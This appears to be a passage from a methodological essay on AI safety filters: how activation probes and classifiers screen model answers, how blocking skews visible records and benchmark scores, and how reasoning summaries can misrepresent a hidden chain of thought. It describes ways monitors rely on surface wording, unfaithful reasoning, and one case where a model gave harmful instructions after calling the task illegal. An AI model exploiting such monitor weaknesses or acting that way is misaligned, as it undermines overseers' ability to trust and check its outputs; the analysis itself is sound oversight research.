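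As in the later cybersecurity safeguard for Fable 5, the probe screens all traffic and escalates only suspicious exchanges. A version of Claude Haiku 4.5, fine-tuned as an exchange classifier, then reads the text and gives its own score, and the system combines the two:

*z*(final) = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

In an invented example, the system blocks an answer when the final score is above 0, and the classifier gives a certain text −1. If the probe's score is 2, the final score is 0.65 and the system blocks the answer. If the probe's score is 0.5, the final score is −0.175 and the same text passes. The classifier also can't block anything on its own, since it runs only after the probe has flagged an exchange.

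Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on live traffic for a month from December 1, 2025, as a *shadow deployment*, which normally means recording a system's verdicts without enforcing them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% for refusal. They compare it with the earlier designs as follows:

| Design | Computation, relative to the older pair | Production traffic refused |
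|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system uses about a fortieth as much computation as the single exchange classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for a general audience, reports that the system adds about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first generation of these filters.

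Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38% to 0.05%, using the first generation's original figure as the baseline. The drop is about a third when measured against the 0.073% in the table, and both intermediate text-only designs had lower refusal rates than the final one. Anthropic also calls the 0.05% a rate "on harmless queries", but the paper counts all production traffic, including any requests that should have been blocked.

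The invented filter blocked about 15% of the occurrences of one text, while the real one, Constitutional Classifiers++, flagged one exchange in 2,000. Passing the real filter therefore barely changes the probabilities for an ordinary answer. It could change them more for a text close to the threshold, but we can't tell how much more from the published rates, because they combine all texts.

### When reading activations amounts to reading the reasoning

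A filter can read activations without invalidating the result. If the weights are fixed, the tokens a model has processed determine its activations, apart from small rounding differences. The result does depend on whether some of those tokens are hidden from the reader.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks from the activations Gemini 2.5 Flash produces while it processes the prompt. The paper also tests combining a probe with a language model. The probe's verdict stands when its score is very low or very high, and the language model classifies the cases in between, about 8% of the total. The combination had a lower error rate than either component alone, though the error bars were wide. This work informed the probes that Google has since deployed. Because the verdict depends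 only on the prompt, a pass reveals nothing about the model's subsequent reasoning beyond what the prompt already revealed.

If a probe also reads the answer's activations but the model writes no hidden chain of thought, *x* and *y* still determine the score. Anyone with the weights could run the same text through the model and get the same verdict. A reader without the weights can still learn from the verdict, much as someone who can't do a long multiplication learns from a calculator. The 20% in the example would then describe the reader's ignorance of the computation, because the model could not have computed the same text in any other way.

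The result fails when the model has a hidden chain of thought. Two different chains can end in the same answer, and the model's activations at each answer token depend partly on the chain. Even a probe that scores only the answer can therefore pass a text after one chain and reject the same text after another.

In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) measured how much a monitor gains from the original computation when there is no chain of thought. They asked four open models whether the writer of an online anecdote was in the wrong, and added a hint about which answer the user preferred. The monitor had to tell whether the hint had changed the model's answer. Some monitors used the original activations, while others used activations the same model produced when it read an altered form of the exchange, for example with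 all the text in one message.

They scored the monitors by AUROC, the probability that a monitor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Monitors with the original activations reached 0.96 to 0.98. The best monitors without them came within 0.014 of those scores, although monitors that read a paraphrase did clearly worse, at 0.87 to 0.91. Asking the models whether the hint had changed their answer gave 0.64 to 0.80. So most of the information the monitors used could be recovered from the text, at least with the right model to read it. The original activations helped more on examples where rewording the anecdote changed the model's behaviour. Every answer in these tests was a single token with two options, so the advantage of having the original activations could be larger or smaller for long answers.

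When a model writes a chain of thought, a probe on its activations can predict whether the final answer will be unsafe better than people or other models that read the text. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) tested this in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* by giving open reasoning models harmful requests. They used the F1 score, which combines how many of a classifier's detections are right with how many of the real cases it finds, up to a maximum of 100. On one 7-billion-parameter model, a linear probe scored 69 to 74 on three benchmarks, and the best text classifier on each scored 52 to 65. In one case, the chain of thought called the task illegal, but the model gave harmful instructions anyway. On two DeepSeek models, the probe again had the highest F1 score, but by another common measure one text classifier roughly matched it on the first model and beat it on the second.

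### What a probe's verdict shows

Engineers fit a probe to labelled examples, so a high score means the new activations resemble those from examples with a particular label. How much we can infer about the reasoning from that resemblance depends on the labels and on what else those examples had in common.

Cunningham and colleagues trained the research version of their probe on labels from a text classifier that rated how harmful each whole exchange was. (Labels from their synthetic training data worked about equally well.) This training doesn't distinguish between a model that recognises a dangerous topic and one that intends to help with it. A model that reads a request for a nerve agent and is about to refuse may well have activations that resemble those from the harmful examples.

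Anthropic's summary goes further, comparing the probe's readings to Claude's "gut intuitions" and saying that patterns meaning roughly "this seems harmful" appear before the model has made a conscious decision. The best support for this is that the probe's scores agreed less closely with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other. This suggests that the probe uses different cues. But the two text classifiers were also built in much the same way, and a linear probe on a different model could disagree with them just because it was built differently. Neither explanation requires the model to have an intuition or to make a conscious decision afterwards.

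Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, ask whether a model "already knows" that a prompt is harmful. They ran prompts through LLaMA-3.1-8B, took the 4,096 activations from the final layer at the last token, and trained a six-layer network with 12.6 million parameters to classify the prompts as harmful or benign from those activations. The network reached F1 scores of 99.1 on WildJailbreak, 82.7 on BeaverTails and 83.5 on AEGIS 2.0. The WildJailbreak score covers only the dataset's plain requests, not its disguised ones.

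Those are good results for such a small classifier, but they don't show that the activations contained information missing from the text. Filters that read only text did about as well, with best scores of 89.9 on BeaverTails and 81.9 on AEGIS 2.0. Khatri and colleagues also conclude that the safety information is *linearly separable*, meaning that a simple weighted sum could pick it out, but they can't show this with a six-layer network, which is not a weighted sum.

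Some probes respond mainly to wording. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on harmful and harmless prompts and got more than 98% accuracy on new prompts from the same datasets. On harmful prompts from other datasets, accuracy fell below 50% in every case and sometimes to almost zero. They then replaced the dangerous content of the harmful prompts but kept the sentence structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions, depending on the model and dataset. When the team reworded the same harmless requests, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of innocent questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original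 datasets.

These were small research probes, each trained on one harmful and one harmless dataset, and commercial developers use much more varied data. Kramár and colleagues, for instance, trained on harmless prompts that closely resemble attacks. Even so, their probes trained on short prompts worked poorly on long ones until the team redesigned how a probe combines its scores across tokens. If a filter does rely on wording, the 140 blocked type B chains in the invented example may share only a few alarming words. A reader could still conclude that a passed answer probably didn't come from type B, but not that it came from better reasoning.

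Changing a probe's training labels can make its scores track the model's behaviour more closely. Li and Zhan (2026), in *Safe Responses Matter*, argue that most filters of this kind learn to recognise risky requests, and so block many that the model would have handled safely. They label each example by the model's answer. If the model refused a harmful request or responded with a warning about the law, the example counts as safe, and only a harmful answer counts as unsafe. Their classifier's score therefore predicts the answer, which makes it more useful for filtering than a score for the topic, but it doesn't show why the model would answer that way.

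A correct early prediction may not be evidence of a plan. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports probes at 20 positions, from the start of the user's request to the end of the input. The probes predicted refusals poorly at most positions, then improved sharply near the end, before the model had written any chain of thought. The paper interprets this to mean that the written reasoning inherits an outcome already set. But turning on the chain of thought changed the usual outcome for up to 30% of prompts, which suggests that the decision is not always final before the reasoning begins.

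A probe can also detect something that plays no part in producing the answer. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, an accurate probe may have picked up a feature that merely tends to accompany the property of interest, or it may have found information that the network's later layers never use. A probe flexible enough to fit noise can score well even when the information isn't there. *Probing the Probes* (2025) checks directly for accompanying features by comparing ordinary linear probes with ones deliberately trained on examples that lack the concept. It finds that accurate probes often rely heavily on spurious correlations.

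To find out whether the model uses what a probe detects, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens to the answer, as Anthropic did with the spider and the ant. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, did this for a probe that detects truthfulness in Google's Gemma-2-9B. They told the model to judge factual statements deceptively, and used a *sparse autoencoder*, which splits activations into thousands of features. They ranked the features by how closely each matched the probe's weights, and again by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to each. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

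Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the model's answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. When the team chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap was smaller, with 12.2% flipped for the shared features and 8.5% for the probe-only ones. Removing the probe-only features also shifted the probe's score about five times as much as removing the shared ones. A filter built on this probe could therefore block one answer and pass another because of features that rarely affect what the model writes.

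## What can be inferred from the whole record of passed and blocked answers?

A filter can distort a count of many answers even if it leaves the evidence in each one unchanged. Someone who collects a thousand visible answers and counts the dangerous ones will usually underestimate how often the first model writes them, because the filter has removed some. How far an analyst can correct the estimate depends on what they know about the filter and the answers it blocked.

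### How filtering changes the mix of answers

Let *a*(*x*, *y*) be the chance that the filter passes the answer *y* to the prompt *x*. Over many runs on the same prompt, the first model writes *y* in a share P(*y* | *x*) of them, and *y* reaches the reader in a share P(*y* | *x*) × *a*(*x*, *y*). Adding up these products over every possible answer gives the overall pass rate, *Z*. The distribution of the answers that readers see is therefore

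P(*y* | *x*, pass) = P(*y* | *x*) × *a*(*x*, *y*) / *Z*

If the filter also reads the chain of thought, *a*(*x*, *y*) is the chance that *y* passes, averaged over all the reasoning that could have led to it.

The formula also works for groups of answers and for a product's whole traffic. In an invented example, a product's first model writes 10,000 answers, 4% of them prohibited. The product's filter blocks 90% of the prohibited answers (its sensitivity) and 1% of the permitted ones (its false-positive rate).

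| | Prohibited | Permitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the first model | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |
| Blocked | 360 | 96 | 456 |
| Passed | 40 | 9,504 | 9,544 |

Here *a* is 0.10 for prohibited answers and 0.99 for permitted ones, and *Z* is 0.9544. Prohibited answers make up 0.04 × 0.10 / 0.9544, or 0.42%, of what readers see, about a tenth of their share in what the model wrote. Among the blocked answers, 79% are prohibited. The other 21% are permitted answers that the filter blocked by mistake. It blocks only one in a hundred permitted answers, but the model writes far more of those than prohibited ones.

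Filtering also changes how answers with a given opening appear to continue. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 answers begin with the same sentence about wearing gloves, and half of those go on to give prohibited instructions. The filter passes about 10 of the prohibited answers and 99 of the others. Readers then see 109 answers with that opening, of which 9% are prohibited, compared with 50% of those the model wrote. Published transcripts therefore reflect the filter as well as the model's own tendencies. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) describes the same effect in a milder kind of selection, which keeps only texts that follow the standard division into tokens. In that case *a* is always 1 or 0, but conditioning on acceptance can still change next-token probabilities dramatically.

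With an input filter, *a* is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels with *Z*. The answers to any one prompt therefore keep their original proportions, and the bias comes from the missing prompts.

### Reversing the selection

To get back to the original distribution, an analyst can divide each answer's visible share by its chance of passing:

P(*y* | *x*) = *Z* × P(*y* | *x*, pass) / *a*(*x*, *y*)

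In the example, counting each of the 40 visible prohibited answers ten times gives 400, and dividing the 9,504 visible permitted answers by 0.99 gives 9,600. This works if the analyst knows *a* and every answer the model might write has some chance of passing.

Where *a* is zero, reweighting cannot recover how often the model writes an answer, because the answer's visible share is zero whether the model never writes it or writes it half the time. An analyst who also has the number of blocks knows how many answers were blocked, but not what they contained.

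Even in the example, reweighting recovers the number of prohibited answers but not necessarily their contents, because the 10% pass rate is an average over all of them. Each prohibited answer may have a one-in-ten chance of passing. But the filter may instead always block explicit instructions, which make up 360 of the 400, and always pass vague hints, which make up the other 40. Counting each hint ten times would then give 400 vague hints and no instructions.

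Very small pass rates also make estimates unreliable. If a type of answer passes 1% of the time, each copy that passes counts as 100 in the estimate of how many the model produced, so one or two extra copies passing by chance raise the estimate by 100 or 200.

Real filters sometimes pass and sometimes block the same text. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) reports that two of six providers refused to process some of its material, which was ordinary encyclopedia text. One of them, Moonshot, blocked ten identical requests in a row, although the same prompt had already passed twice. Ten blocks in a row are compatible with a pass rate as high as 26%, so a short run of blocks can't establish that *a* is zero. Both providers accepted smaller collections of documents and rejected most or all of the largest, since each added document is another chance to trigger the filter.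 A record of what passed would therefore contain too many short prompts.

A judge that picks the best of several drafts selects in the same way. If the model writes *n* drafts and the judge keeps the one with the highest score, a draft survives only when the other *n* − 1 all score lower. Let *F* be the chance that a random draft scores lower than *y*. Provided there are no ties, *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) shows that *y* is the winning draft with probability

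P(*y* | *x*) × *n* × *F*ⁿ⁻¹

This is the selection formula with *a* = *F*ⁿ⁻¹ and *Z* = 1/*n*, because one draft in *n* is kept. With four drafts, an answer of median quality appears half as often as the model writes it, and one of nearly the highest quality appears almost four times as often.

### Estimating from the number of blocks

An analyst who knows the filter's error rates can estimate how often the first model writes prohibited answers without reading any of them. Let π be the share of prohibited answers, *s* the sensitivity, *f* the false-positive rate and *b* the share of answers that the filter blocks. Some blocks fall on prohibited answers and the rest on permitted ones, so

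*b* = *s*π + *f*(1 − π)

and solving for π gives

π = (*b* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

In the example this is (0.0456 − 0.01) / 0.89, which is 0.04, the true 4%.

The method is called the *Rogan–Gladen correction* and comes from medicine, where a screening test misses some patients and flags some healthy people. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), Rogan and Gladen explained that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and showed how to adjust it. Language models that grade other models' answers make the same two kinds of mistake as a filter, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction for them.

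The correction depends heavily on the error rates that go into it. With the same 456 blocks, different assumptions give these results:

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed false-positive rate | Estimated share prohibited | Prohibited answers that should have passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 4.0% | 40 |
| 90% | 2% | 2.9% | 29 |
| 90% | 0% | 5.1% | 51 |
| 60% | 1% | 6.0% | 241 |
| 90% | 5% | Below zero | – |

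An error of one percentage point in the false-positive rate changes the estimate by about one point, while an error of 30 points in the sensitivity changes it by only two. When most answers are permitted, a small error in the rate at which the filter wrongly blocks them accounts for a large share of all blocks.

The last column can help catch bad assumptions. If the sensitivity were 60%, a random sample of 1,000 visible answers would contain about 25 prohibited ones. The true figure is about 4, so a few hours of reading would expose the error. With a false-positive rate of 2%, the same sample would contain about 3, which is too close to 4 to tell the difference.

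The false-positive rate is also hard to measure well. An analyst who tests the example's filter on 100 permitted answers has a 37% chance of seeing no false alarms, and would then arrive at 5.1%. Published calibration sets aren't much bigger. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge which pairs of items from peer reviews were similar, and applied the correction to 65,704 pairs. Its false-positive rate came from 94 dissimilar pairs, of which GPT-5.4 got 3 wrong. The study accounts for this uncertainty in its confidence intervals. It also sets the estimate to zero whenever the share of flagged pairs is below the false-positive rate, because the estimate would otherwise be negative.

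*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* also lists the assumption that the error rates are the same across the whole set. For a filter, this assumption is most doubtful when someone compares two models. Suppose 4% of a second model's answers are also prohibited, but their language is more roundabout, so the filter catches only 60% of them. The filter blocks 240 prohibited answers and 96 permitted ones, or 3.36% of the total. An analyst who still assumes a 90% catch rate estimates that 2.7% of the answers are prohibited and wrongly concludes that the second model is safer, although both models write prohibited answers at the same rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) likewise allows one calibration to be used for several models only on the assumption that the judge treats them all alike.

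The correction becomes unreliable when the filter is barely better than chance. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) requires the sensitivity to exceed the false-positive rate. If these rates are 5% and 1%, the correction divides by their difference, 0.04, which makes any error in the block rate 25 times larger in the estimate.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a language-model judge that monitored agents carrying out transactions and caught roughly a fifth of the known failure patterns. The paper calculates, as an illustration, that if such a judge flags 10% of cases, the true failure rate could be anywhere from 29% to 56%. The judge flagged nothing in one set, and the paper argues that a flag rate of zero can't put any bound on the true rate without independent human labels. That is right if the judge's sensitivity on the material is unknown, since it could be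 zero. But if tests on similar cases had shown a sensitivity of 20%, no flags in 10,000 cases would be good evidence that problems were rare.

### When nothing is known about the blocked answers

Suppose the analyst has read all 9,544 visible answers in the example and found the 40 prohibited ones, but doesn't know how accurate the filter is. Anywhere from none to all of the 456 blocked answers could be prohibited, so the total is between 40 and 496 of the 10,000 answers, a rate of **0.40% to 4.96%**.

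The gap between the two limits is 4.56 percentage points, the same as the share of answers the filter blocked. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) gives this as a general result and credits the approach to Manski, who proposed it in 1989. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), Cochran had already used worst-case limits for surveys with missing data in 1953, but gave them up because they were often too wide to be useful.

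Nobody can do better without further assumptions. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) explains why. If an outcome's chance of going missing depends on the outcome itself, we can't determine that chance from the observed data, so we can't determine the average either. A safety filter creates this situation by design, because it is meant to block all the bad answers and only those.

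The limits also cover cases where *a* is zero. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) deals with a similar gap in conference reviewing, where a new way of assigning papers would pair some reviewers with papers the old way never allowed them to review. Reweighting old reviews can't supply scores for those pairings, so the study gives them all the lowest possible score, then all the highest, and reports both averages.

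Even wide limits can rule out some estimates, such as the 6.0% that came from assuming a sensitivity of 60%. A modest assumption can narrow the limits a lot. If the analyst is confident only that the false-positive rate is at most 2%, then no more than 193 of the blocks can be mistakes, and at least 3.0% of the answers are prohibited.

A provider that keeps the blocked answers can estimate the overall rate of prohibited answers much more accurately by reading some of them. If 79 out of a random 100 are prohibited, the overall rate is probably between 3.7% and 4.3%. This isn't possible with an input filter, which leaves no answers to read.

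### The 585 blocked puzzles of EnigmaForge

*EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026), a benchmark published in September, shows how little the answers that pass can reveal when a filter blocks nearly everything. The benchmark hides logic puzzles in invented letters, receipts and logbooks. The model has to work out the facts and then take the action that the documents' rules require. In some versions it also has to notice that there is a puzzle. The puzzles are about harmless subjects such as crates and harbour fees.

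Eisner gave 600 of these items to each of 25 models. For Claude Fable 5.1, the provider's filter stopped 585 attempts and one more failed in transmission. On the 14 that got through, the model scored between 0.91 and a perfect 1.00 for recovering the facts, and it solved ten completely.

The main leaderboard averages over all 600 items and counts missing answers as zero. Fable 5.1 comes last, with a fact score of 0.023 and complete solutions on 1.7% of the items. These numbers mostly reflect the filter, since only 14 of the 600 answers (2.3%) passed it. Eisner calls the affected scores lower bounds and reports the blocks separately, but still ranks the models by these scores.

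The 585 blocked items should not be described as "failed" because, on Eisner's account, the filter stopped them before the model saw them. Calling them "solved" would require them to resemble the 14 that passed, and nothing in the data establishes that. Several of the 14 were among the hardest in the set, which counts against the idea that only easy puzzles got through. But the filter may have reacted to wording or format, which could also affect how well the model does. Even if the 14 were a random sample, ten complete solutions would be compatible with a true success rate from about 42% to 92%. With no assumption about the blocked items, the rate lies between 1.7% and 99.3%.

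In the results for Claude Opus 5, *a* appears to be zero for puzzles in formal notation. The filter blocked the answers to all 120 of these puzzles but let through most of the answers to the prose versions. No reweighting of the prose answers can show how Opus 5 handles formal notation.

Blocks also change the rankings in the middle of the table, where their effect is easier to miss. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, answered all 600 items and scored 0.680. Claude Fable 5 ranked five places lower with 0.625, but it answered only 393 items. It averaged about 0.95 on those, and without blocks its score on the full set could have been anything from 0.63 to 0.97. Eisner argues that any benchmark that counts refusals as failures also measures how well each model's prompts pass the filter, and these two results support that.

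### Blocks recorded as refusals

In safety tests, researchers tend to make the opposite mistake and count a block in the model's favour. If someone recorded the 456 blocks in the invented example as refusals by the first model, 360 of those supposed refusals would be prohibited answers that the model had written.

Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, asked four models to state their safety rules and then tested whether they followed them. All four ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. In one example, Azure's filter blocked the request "How do I hunt down a human?" before OpenAI's o4-mini could generate anything, and Mittal recorded a refusal. The models' stated rules nearly always required refusing the harmful test prompts, so each such block raised the model's consistency score. o4-mini was the most consistent, scoring 0.80 against 0.55 for the next best model. Mittal links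 this to its being a reasoning model, but the filter may explain part of the lead. Mittal doesn't report how many blocks occurred but marked them in the data, so anyone with the records could recompute the scores without them.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) counted filter blocks separately from the model's own refusals. It gave AI agents 61 routine biology tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks with a concealed hazard. On the routine tasks, the provider's filter blocked 40% of GPT-5.5's attempts, and the model itself declined 4%. Because the model had no chance to decline the blocked attempts, it might have declined anywhere from 4% to 44% of all attempts without the filter.

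The headline refusal rates in *BioSecBench-Refusal* combine the models' own refusals with blocks by filters, and Wintermute and colleagues write that "models" refuse legitimate research more often than the concealed threats. For most of the systems they tested, that pattern comes mainly from the filters. They also found that systems with high refusal rates on one set of tasks had high rates on the other, and infer that refusals respond to the surface wording of a request. This is a reasonable conclusion about the filters, but we can learn much less from it about the models behind them.

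In *Code as a Weapon*, Young and Moody (2026) had five models sort 6,675 prompts into requests for malicious code and requests for harmful knowledge. One model, gpt-oss-120b, returned no label for 123 prompts because a filter at the company routing the requests had rejected them. Young and Moody worked this out by repeating the requests and checking that harmless ones still went through. They correctly treated the labels as missing, but they also called the 123 cases the model's "refusals", although the filter, not the model, had rejected the prompts. A small overall rate of missing data can also hide a serious gap in one part of the data. Here, the missing labels affected under 2% of all the prompts but 22% of those from one source.

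Recording a block as a refusal is sound if the claim is about the whole system. *BioDisclose* (2026), which tests whether AI systems reveal dangerous biomedical details, labels blocked requests as no disclosure in its main analysis because the user received nothing. It reports the number of blocks separately and repeats the analysis without them. Zhao and Lin's *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tests office agents on pairs of tasks, one that the agent should carry out and one that it shouldn't. It counts a block as a safe stop on the forbidden task, unless the harm has already happened, and as a failure on the legitimate one. This rule would accurately describe a system whose filter blocked everything, giving it a perfect safety score and no credit for legitimate tasks.

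*Harm or Humor* (2026), a benchmark on harmful jokes, counts blocked or empty outputs as "harmful" so that no model benefits from having difficult items left out. Blocks affected well under 1% of its samples, so the choice made little difference there. But across these studies, researchers have counted a blocked output as a refusal, a safe outcome, a failure, a missing value and a harmful classification. Comparing the studies' figures for a given model therefore requires knowing how each one treated blocks.

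### A new filter in front of the same model

The visible record can also change over time while the first model stays the same. On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a new version of the classifier that decides which biology questions Fable 5 may answer, in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. At launch, Anthropic had blocked almost all biology questions so that it could release the model for other uses while it refined the classifier. It then rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses and retrained it on new data produced from those rules. In the company's own tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%.

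The announcement describes no change to Fable 5 itself. In the selection formula, *a* changed while P(*y* | *x*) stayed the same. In July, the fallback model would often have answered questions about lab results or symptoms. In late August, Fable 5 would have answered more of them. If the answers got better, that was because a different model was writing them, not because Fable 5 had learned more biology or become more willing to discuss it. The fallback model for biology had also changed, from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, so questions that were still blocked could get different answers too.

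Anthropic doesn't give the number of fallbacks before or after, or the share of dangerous requests that the new classifier misses. It says only that the classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research.

An analyst who keeps using the old error rates after such an update will misjudge the model. Suppose the same kind of retraining cut the invented filter's false-positive rate by 85%, from 1% to 0.15%, and left its sensitivity at 90%. Out of 10,000 answers, the filter would now block 374 instead of 456. With the old 1% rate, the Rogan–Gladen correction would estimate that 3.1% of the model's answers are prohibited, although the true share is still 4%. The analyst would wrongly conclude that the model had cut its prohibited answers by almost a quarter. Rewriting the rules may also change which answers count as prohibited, so the earlier and later estimates would measure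 different things.

The August update is unusually easy to interpret because only one component was reported to have changed. By contrast, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 together with new safeguards. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, partly because the company now permits the model to search for software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. If Fable 5.1 answers more security questions than Fable 5 did, the cause could be the model, the classifier or the policy, and a log of visible answers isn't enough to tell which.

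## What does a summary of the reasoning still show?

Some products show a second model's summary of the chain of thought alongside the answer. If the summary mentions a topic, that is good evidence that the topic came up in the chain of thought, but leaving a topic out is weak evidence that it didn't. We can learn little from a summary alone about whether anything in the chain of thought determined the answer.

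### What providers show

According to a 2025 version of Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, developers using Claude 3.7 Sonnet received the full chain of thought, while those using the newer Claude 4 models received summaries. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that no setting now returns the raw text. On the newest models, developers get the summary only if they ask for it. Each response also includes an encrypted copy of the full chain of thought, which the developer sends back on the next turn so the model can continue from it.

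The answering model never receives the summary, so the summary can change later reasoning only through what the user writes after reading it. A blocked or replaced answer can also change later reasoning, because the model receives that answer as input.

OpenAI doesn't expose the raw reasoning text of its hosted models either. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes how developers can request a summary, whose level of detail depends on the model. Anyone can download the weights of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, however, so whoever runs them can read the full chain of thought.

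*Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern models in use, reports that Google's Vertex AI console displays the full thinking, while programs that call the model receive only a cryptographic signature. This claim needs checking, because the paper also reports that Anthropic returns raw reasoning by default, which Anthropic's documentation contradicts.

Anthropic and OpenAI both report how many tokens the hidden reasoning used. In a sample response from OpenAI, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens were reasoning, and the company says hard problems can take tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. A reader who gets a 100-word summary of 20,000 tokens of reasoning can tell that nearly all of it is missing, but can't tell what the missing parts contained.

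The record can also be empty for reasons unrelated to the reasoning. With Claude, an empty thinking block usually means that the developer hasn't asked for summaries, and a redacted one means that Anthropic withheld part of the reasoning for safety. If the model skipped thinking, there is no block. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, someone who appears to be a staff member wrote that missing summaries are expected with o3 under some conditions, particularly when a request includes tools.

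Between actions, Opus 5.5 and several other recent Claude models can write progress notes for the person watching. If the developer has asked for summaries, these notes arrive in the same format as summarised reasoning, so someone studying the model's reasoning could mistake them for part of it. In summaries from Opus 4.6 and earlier, the first few lines are more detailed than the rest, so a comparison of how old and new models begin their reasoning would partly measure this difference in summarising.

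### Why they hide the rest

OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises against showing users the raw text because it might contain harmful content or reveal instructions that the developer gave the model in confidence. OpenAI recommends showing a summary instead, as it does in its own products, where the summarising model also acts as a filter by reviewing the text and blocking harmful content.

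Anthropic's main stated reason for withholding Claude's full reasoning is to prevent distillation. In *Preserved thinking*, the company argues that a model trained on this reasoning could inherit Claude's capabilities without the safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks. Preventing this also serves Anthropic's commercial interests by protecting it from competitors.

Hiding the chain of thought also helps safety research, because a provider has less reason to train the model to make its reasoning presentable. OpenAI says it aims to avoid strong optimisation pressure on chains of thought, since this can change what the model writes in them.

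Anthropic also tries to stop users from prompting Claude to reveal its chain of thought. On Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, classifiers block requests for a word-for-word copy of Claude's reasoning, including requests to send the whole chain of thought to an outside destination. Many other blocked requests go to a fallback model, but these do not. Developers see the category "reasoning_extraction", and Anthropic advises them to change the prompt instead of trying another model.

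A refusal of this kind comes from the classifier, so it isn't a sign that the model is concealing something. It does prevent outside researchers from checking a summary against a copy of the reasoning written out by the model. Such a copy would be imperfect evidence anyway, because the model would be generating it anew and might not reproduce the original accurately.

### Two gaps

A summary may not reflect a model's internal computation for two reasons. The model may write a chain of thought that doesn't match how it reached the answer (the *faithfulness gap*). A second model may then leave out, rearrange or add material when it summarizes that chain of thought (the *summary gap*).

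The gap between a model's computation and its chain of thought is independent of the gap between the chain of thought and its summary. A perfect summary of a misleading chain of thought would be just as misleading. A summary could also omit the important part of a chain of thought that describes the computation well. Reading the full chain of thought removes only the second gap.

Suppose a user asks how to clear a blocked drain and mentions that there is already bleach in it. In an invented example, the chain of thought runs:

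1. The drain is blocked and has bleach in it.
2. Suggest vinegar and baking soda.
3. No, vinegar and bleach give off chlorine gas.
4. Suggest a plunger instead.
5. Bleach could splash, so mention gloves.
6. Tell them to wait half an hour first.

Each of these summaries changes one thing:

| Change | Text of the summary | What a reader might wrongly infer |
|---|---|---|
| Drops the false start in line 2 | "Vinegar would react with the bleach, so I'll suggest a plunger." | The model saw the danger from the beginning |
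| Moves line 5 ahead of line 4 | "I considered the risk of splashing, then settled on a plunger." | The risk of splashing influenced the choice |
| Supplies a reason for line 6 | "I'll suggest waiting half an hour to let the fumes clear." | The model had this reason for the delay |

The summary that drops the false start contains nothing untrue, but if a model begins with a dangerous suggestion in one chain out of ten and always corrects itself, a researcher who reads only summaries like this one would put the rate at zero. If the summariser reorders the steps, the researcher can't reliably tell which step led to which. A justification that the summariser adds is the hardest change to notice because it may be sensible, and the researcher would then attribute the summariser's knowledge to the first model.

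A summariser may drop false starts because it was instructed to. For *R3* (2025), a project on training models to grade answers, researchers passed DeepSeek-R1's traces back through the model with an instruction to remove "redundant or unnecessary thinking loops" and keep the tone, style and progression of thought. A wrong turn that the model later corrects could easily count as an unnecessary loop, and the preserved tone would make its removal hard to spot. Human annotators rated the project's traces an average of 2.9 out of 3 for factual correctness and 2.8 for logical coherence. Those scores don't measure completeness, and removing a mistake can raise both.

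*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) used another prompt, with instructions to summarize the "key events and outcomes" of an R1 trace in under 100 words. A summary focused on outcomes is likely to omit the alternatives that the model considered and rejected.

OpenAI's documentation includes a sample reasoning summary for the question "What is the capital of France?" The summary, written in the first person, mentions adding "just a hint of that charm", meaning the charm of Paris, but the answer is only "The capital of France is Paris." The model may have considered a more colourful reply and dropped it, or the summariser may have added the idea. We can't tell which without the chain of thought.

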